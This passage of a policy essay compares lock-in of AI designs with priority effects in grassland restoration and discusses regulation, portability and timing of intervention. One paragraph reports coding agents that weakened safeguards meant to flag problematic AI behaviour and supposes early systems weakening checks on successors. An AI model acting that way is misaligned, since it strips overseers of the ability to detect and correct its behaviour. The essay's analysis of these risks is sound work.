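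This would be mutual non-invasibility, but Williams assumes it without proving it. Williams treats the two outcomes as attractors, states toward which a system tends to move, and infers that the first to dominate will persist. The accompanying model of intelligence lists functions such as storing information, recalling it and reasoning. The invasion test can't be applied because the model doesn't give the rate at which a small decentralized network would grow in a world dominated by AGI, or the reverse.

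Even a real attractor may be reversible. In the earlier competition example, a newcomer that died out when rare could still displace the incumbent if it began with more than a fifth of the incumbent's numbers. A change in the surroundings could also remove the attractor. Williams writes in one place that moving between the two patterns becomes "increasingly difficult", which is easier to defend than the claim that it becomes impossible.

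The argument for the decentralized side also does not account for the fact that a network can survive the loss of some members and still lose to a competitor. Williams says that a decentralized network would be resilient because it has no single point of failure and keeps integrating new members. However, its openness to new members might make it easier for a centralized system to enter.

Williams supports the claim with comparisons to physics, biology and David's and Arthur's work on technology, and proposes simulations and historical case studies to test it. A simulation would have to allow either outcome to be reversed, and then show when it could not be. It would also need to include forces that work against the leader, such as regulation or public resistance. Jedlička criticizes two other forecasts for including only feedback that increases the danger, and the same criticism applies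 here.

### Permanent decisions during a temporary lead

An early AI design can have permanent effects even if its dominance is temporary, just as a temporary priority effect can cause a permanent extinction. People might make an irreversible decision while that design is dominant, and a better design that arrived later could not undo it.

Suppose that each year in which general agents dominate carries a 5% chance of an irreversible and harmful decision, and that the chance would be 1% under a safer design. These figures are invented:

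| Length of the lead | Chance under general agents | Chance under the safer design |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 2% |
| 10 years | 40% | 10% |

The order of arrival makes a difference of 8 percentage points if the lead lasts two years and about 30 if it lasts ten. If both designs carried the same risk, the order would make no difference, however long the lead lasted. Anyone who argues that a temporary lead is dangerous therefore has to explain how the leading design makes a bad decision more likely.

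An early AI system that helps build its successors could shut out safer designs by giving bad advice, acting without permission or weakening the checks on later systems. EconoTimes reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. OpenAI found the problem, so the change could be reversed. But if agents help maintain the tests their successors must pass, one undetected mistake could affect several generations of models.

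Faster research makes the length of a lead harder to judge. If AI progress doubles in speed, a one-year lead covers as much development as a two-year lead did before, and people may face more important decisions in that time. But the developers of a safer design might catch up sooner if they can use the same agents.

Many costly decisions are reversible. A company can rebuild its software or withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. Finnveden and colleagues give an example from further in the future, in which independent groups send out space colonies in different directions and can never again all coordinate.

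A lead can also become permanent gradually. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to extend its stability to a few centuries. This could happen under a safer design too, if its developers used their lead to make a mistaken idea of safety permanent.

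## Ways to keep room for later designs

Restoration ecologists use priority effects by giving the species they want a head start over unwanted ones. Much of this work comes from California, where annual plants from the Mediterranean have replaced native perennial grasses on about nine million hectares. The annuals sprout earlier and grow faster, so native seedlings come up among plants that are already using the water and light.

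Young, Stuble and colleagues (2017), in *Using priority effects to manipulate competitive relationships in restoration*, tested whether sowing the natives first would help. At each of three Californian sites, they sowed four native grasses in small plots and added four exotic annual grasses at the same time, two weeks later, a year later or not at all, with five plots for each treatment. They weeded out other species during the first season and followed the plots until the fourth.

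| Sowing of the exotic grasses | Native cover after one season | Native cover after four seasons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 50% |
| With the natives | 2% | 24% |
| Two weeks after the natives | 33% | 40% |
| One year after the natives | Exotics not yet sown | 54% |

Competition from exotics sown at the same time reduced native cover by 26 percentage points by the fourth season. Giving the natives a two-week head start prevented 16 points of that loss, and a one-year head start prevented all of it.

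An earlier experiment suggests why such a short lead can last. Vaughn and Young (2015), in *Short-term priority over exotic annuals increases the initial density and longer-term cover*, gave native grasses the same two-week start and followed them for three years. At the end, the plants were no bigger than native grasses sown at the same time as exotics, but there were over 50% more of them. The head start had let more seedlings survive, and the extra plants were still there after the early difference in size had disappeared.

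Giving some species a head start can also leave more room for invaders. In other plots at the same three sites, native forbs covered 35% of the ground after four seasons if they had a year's start over native grasses, and 21% if the two groups started together. But in *Priority Treatment Leaves Grassland Restoration Vulnerable to Invasion*, Stuble and Young (2020) found that the plots with early forbs also contained more non-native plants, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Giving the grasses a head start caused no such increase. Most of the invaders were grasses, and established native grasses may compete with them more directly than forbs do.

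It is uncertain how long these benefits usually last. Halassy, Batáry and colleagues (2023) combined 29 results in *Meta-analysis identifies native priority as a mechanism that supports the restoration* and found that sowing natives first reduced the performance of invasive plants by more than 60%. The effect was not statistically clear in field experiments alone, or in experiments longer than six months. Few long experiments qualified, so this may reflect a lack of data. Weidlich, Nelson and colleagues found some priority effect in 40 of the 42 plant experiments in *Priority effects and ecological restoration*, but 57% of the experiments lasted less than a year. They also ask whether the benefit of a second sowing justifies the expense.

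A land manager can change the order in which species arrive, reduce the established species' advantage, or keep supplying seed of the species it excludes. Each method has a counterpart in technology policy.

### Changing the order of arrival

A government could change the order in which AI designs arrive by holding back a risky design until it meets a safety standard. This helps a safer design only if its developers can use the delay. The native grasses benefited from a two-week delay because their seeds were already in the ground. If a safer design needs five more years of research, delaying general agents by six months won't let it arrive first. A pause that applies equally to every design doesn't change the order.

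The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a rule. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, but this advantage over newer models is probably small, because companies replace their models often and new versions have to comply at once. The requirement may make general agents safer, but it came after they were in wide use and doesn't reserve any part of the market for another design.

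Safety requirements can protect incumbents, because testing costs take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. A required test that cost $5 million, for example, would use a seventh of what LawZero had raised by the spring of 2026. The AI Act limits this problem by applying its strictest duties mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computation.

### Reducing the incumbent's advantage

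In *Invasion timing affects multiple scales, metrics, and facets of biodiversity outcomes*, Ladouceur, Wohlwend and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with changing the order of arrival. On a former cornfield in Missouri, they sowed 30 native species and an invasive Asian legume that thrives in poor soil because it can use nitrogen from the air. They sowed the legume either with the natives or three years later. They also fertilized some plots every year, expecting richer soil to reduce the legume's advantage.

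After seven years, delaying the legume's arrival had greatly increased forb diversity, while fertilizer had made much less difference. The legume also grows fast and may release chemicals that harm its neighbours, and fertilizer removes neither advantage. Keeping the legume out for three years took repeated spraying with herbicide.

A brief setback for the incumbent may do little to help a newcomer. *Invasive‐dominated grasslands in Hawaiʻi are resilient to disturbance* reports that native shrub seedlings came up after a disturbance, but most died within 20 months, probably because the invasive grasses grew back. Similarly, a scandal that drives customers away from an AI product for a few months would help a safer design only if it became established before they returned.

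In technology, the usual ways to reduce an incumbent's advantage are interoperability, which lets products from different companies work together, and data portability, which lets customers take their data with them. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a rival, and from January 2027 it bans switching charges. These rules make leaving easier, but staff still have to learn a new system.

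In the earlier hospital example, a general agent was worth 10 to a hospital by itself, and whichever design was established gained a further 2. Suppose portability rules cut that 2 to 0.5. A safer design worth 11 would now displace an established general agent, 11 to 10.5, whereas before it would have lost, 12 to 11. A safer design worth 9 would still lose. It could have won only by launching first and gaining the full 2, which the rules would also cut to 0.5. Reducing the advantage of incumbency therefore helps late designs that buyers already prefer, but makes it harder to protect a safer design that they like slightly less.

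### Supplying what the incumbent excludes

Sometimes an excluded species is missing mainly because its seeds don't arrive. In *Competition, seed limitation, disturbance, and reestablishment of California native annual forbs*, Seabloom, Borer and colleagues (2003) studied native wildflowers that had become confined to poor, rocky soil. They used 48 plots on and near the surrounding grassland, mowing some, mowing and burning others, and leaving the rest alone. They sowed two native species in half the plots in each group. Without added seed, mowing and burning didn't help the natives. A single sowing increased their numbers even among dense exotic plants, and the effect was generally still visible after four years.

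Adding more seed is not always enough to establish a species. Wilsey, Kaul and Polley (2023), in *Establishment from seed is more important for exotic than for native plant*, added over 8,000 seeds per square metre to established plots in Texas. Exotic species heavily invaded 9 of the 18 plot types that each held a single native species, but natives invaded only 2 of the 18 that each held a single exotic species. In mixed plots, the native and exotic communities had become no more alike after three growing seasons. Supplying seed works if the species can grow from small numbers once it arrives, which the invasion test measures.

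Public research funding can play a similar role for technology. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million and offers researchers grants and computing time. Such funding can keep unusual ideas alive, but much alignment research aims to improve general agents. The sum is also far too small to train a leading model. A funder could still keep a small team and a working prototype ready for when a failure makes buyers look for alternatives. To judge whether funding helps designs enter the market, researchers would have to track which projects find users after publication.

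Preserved datasets work somewhat like a seed bank. In June 2025 Harvard released the text of nearly a million public-domain books for training AI. Like old web archives, these books contain no AI-generated text, but they are out of date and help established companies as much as newcomers.

Governments can also help later designs find customers. A US government memorandum of April 2025 directs federal agencies to avoid dependence on a single AI supplier by writing data and model portability into their contracts. These terms make it easier to leave a supplier but provide no money for safety. In the hospital example, the established agent was worth 12 to the hospital and the safer design 9, but the safer design also spared other people harm worth 4. A public bonus of slightly more than 3 would persuade the hospital to switch and would cost less than the harm it prevented.

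How a government distributes such support may matter. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who can either reorganize their work around an AI system or just use it for convenience. The larger benefits appear only when enough colleagues reorganize. Suppose that ten clinics have 20 doctors each, a clinic needs 12 to reorganize, and there is money to support 60 doctors. Dividing the money evenly would support only six doctors in each clinic, so no clinic would reach 12, while concentrating it would allow five clinics to do so. In the model, even a temporary success makes the next attempt easier because the clinic has already adapted, though this benefit can disappear if doctors lose trust in their employer. These predictions come from a mathematical model, not from hospital data.

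### A new supplier or a new design

Many of these measures could increase competition without letting in a different design, because customers may only move from one general agent to another.

| Measure | Helps a rival with the same design | Helps a different design |
|---|---|---|
| Portable customer data | Yes | Only if the design can use those data |
| Shared tool protocols | Yes | Yes, if they allow steps such as human approval |
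| Contracts that ask for an autonomous agent | Yes | No |
| Contracts that specify results and safety limits | Yes | Yes |
| Grants reserved for designs that work differently | No | Yes |
| Archives of human writing | Yes | Yes |

The wording of a contract can exclude later designs. If a hospital asks for "an agent that books appointments without staff", it rules out a system that proposes bookings for a nurse to approve. If it instead sets limits on waiting times, staff hours and booking errors, both systems can compete. The approval system may still lose because it uses more staff time, but the hospital will have measured that time.

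To check whether a policy opens the market to new designs, a regulator would have to count how many buyers chose a different kind of system, because market shares by company can't show this.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Governments also have to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He recommended favouring technologies that let people find and correct mistakes at low cost.

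Some harmful delays are not examples of this dilemma. MCP's designers could have required the login check earlier without predicting anything, because the danger and its remedy were already known.

When the danger is uncertain, the choice depends on how likely and how severe it is. As an invented example, suppose that requiring a safer design now costs 10. If the government waits and the established design proves dangerous, the harm costs 10 and replacing the design costs another 40. Alternatively, the government can spend 2 now on making the design easy to replace, which reduces the later replacement cost to 15. The expected costs are:

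| Chance that the established design is dangerous | Require the safer design now | Wait | Make the established design easy to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 | 14.5 |

Keeping flexibility is the best choice in the middle row, where the danger is too likely to ignore but not likely enough to justify requiring the safer design now. Flexibility is much less useful against irreversible harm. If the harm were 200 instead of 10, requiring the safer design now would have the lowest expected loss even at a 5% chance of danger.

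### The case against variety

One drawback of keeping several designs in use is that it divides effort. Suppose a serious fault appears about once in a million hours of use, and customers use AI for two million hours a year. If they all use one design, its engineers will see the fault about twice a year. If two designs share the market equally and each has such a fault, each team will see its own only about once a year. Safety researchers would also have to split their time between designs or learn to inspect both.

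Having several competing protocols may also weaken common standards, because programmers have to add each security check several times and careless companies can choose the protocol with the fewest checks.

Keeping a market open to safer designs also leaves it open to dangerous ones. The Californian plots with early forbs had room for the native grasses that the researchers planned to add a year later, but non-native plants took some of it. Similarly, an interface that lets any agent connect will admit agents that ignore instructions as readily as those that wait for approval. A regulator could require every agent to pass the same safety test before connecting, though this would make entry harder for small developers.

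Variety among established designs doesn't necessarily leave room for new ones. In the Texas experiment, mixtures of native species resisted exotic seedlings better than single native species did. Several established AI designs might likewise meet nearly every need between them and leave less room for a new one. Preserving existing designs and making it easy for new ones to enter are separate aims, and a policy may serve one at the expense of the other.

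### Putting a safe design first

If the order of arrival can decide which design wins, a government might establish a safe one first. Its early start would then protect it, as it protected the early native grasses. General agents are already established in office work and programming, so this approach suits fields where no AI design is established yet, such as parts of hospital care or the control of electricity networks.

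The government could choose wrongly, and incumbency would then make the mistake hard to correct. Restoration ecologists face the same risk. *Co-seeding grasses and forbs supports restoration of species-rich grasslands* reports that sowing a grass before forbs reduced both forb cover and the number of forb species. Adding forbs later was costly and usually less successful, because they could establish only after the existing vegetation was removed.

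Predicting which species will benefit most from a head start is also hard. In the experiment by Young and colleagues, forbs gained from a year's start over grasses, but grasses gained little from a year's start over forbs. An eight-year experiment that Weidlich and colleagues cite had the opposite result, with effects lasting longer when grasses came first. These researchers could identify every species and repeat each treatment in many plots, whereas a government choosing an AI design would have far less information.

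The earlier calculation changes if the supposedly safer design might be no safer. When the established design had a 50% chance of being dangerous, requiring the safer one immediately had the lowest expected loss, at 10. If there is also a 30% chance that the replacement is no safer, the government would still face the original danger in those cases, which adds 0.3 × 25, or 7.5, to the expected loss. The total of 17.5 is more than the 14.5 for keeping the established design easy to replace.

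A government could limit the damage by establishing the safer design in a few regions for a fixed period and requiring hospitals there to keep their data portable. The trial would also provide the regional comparison needed to test whether the order in which designs arrive decides which one hospitals use.
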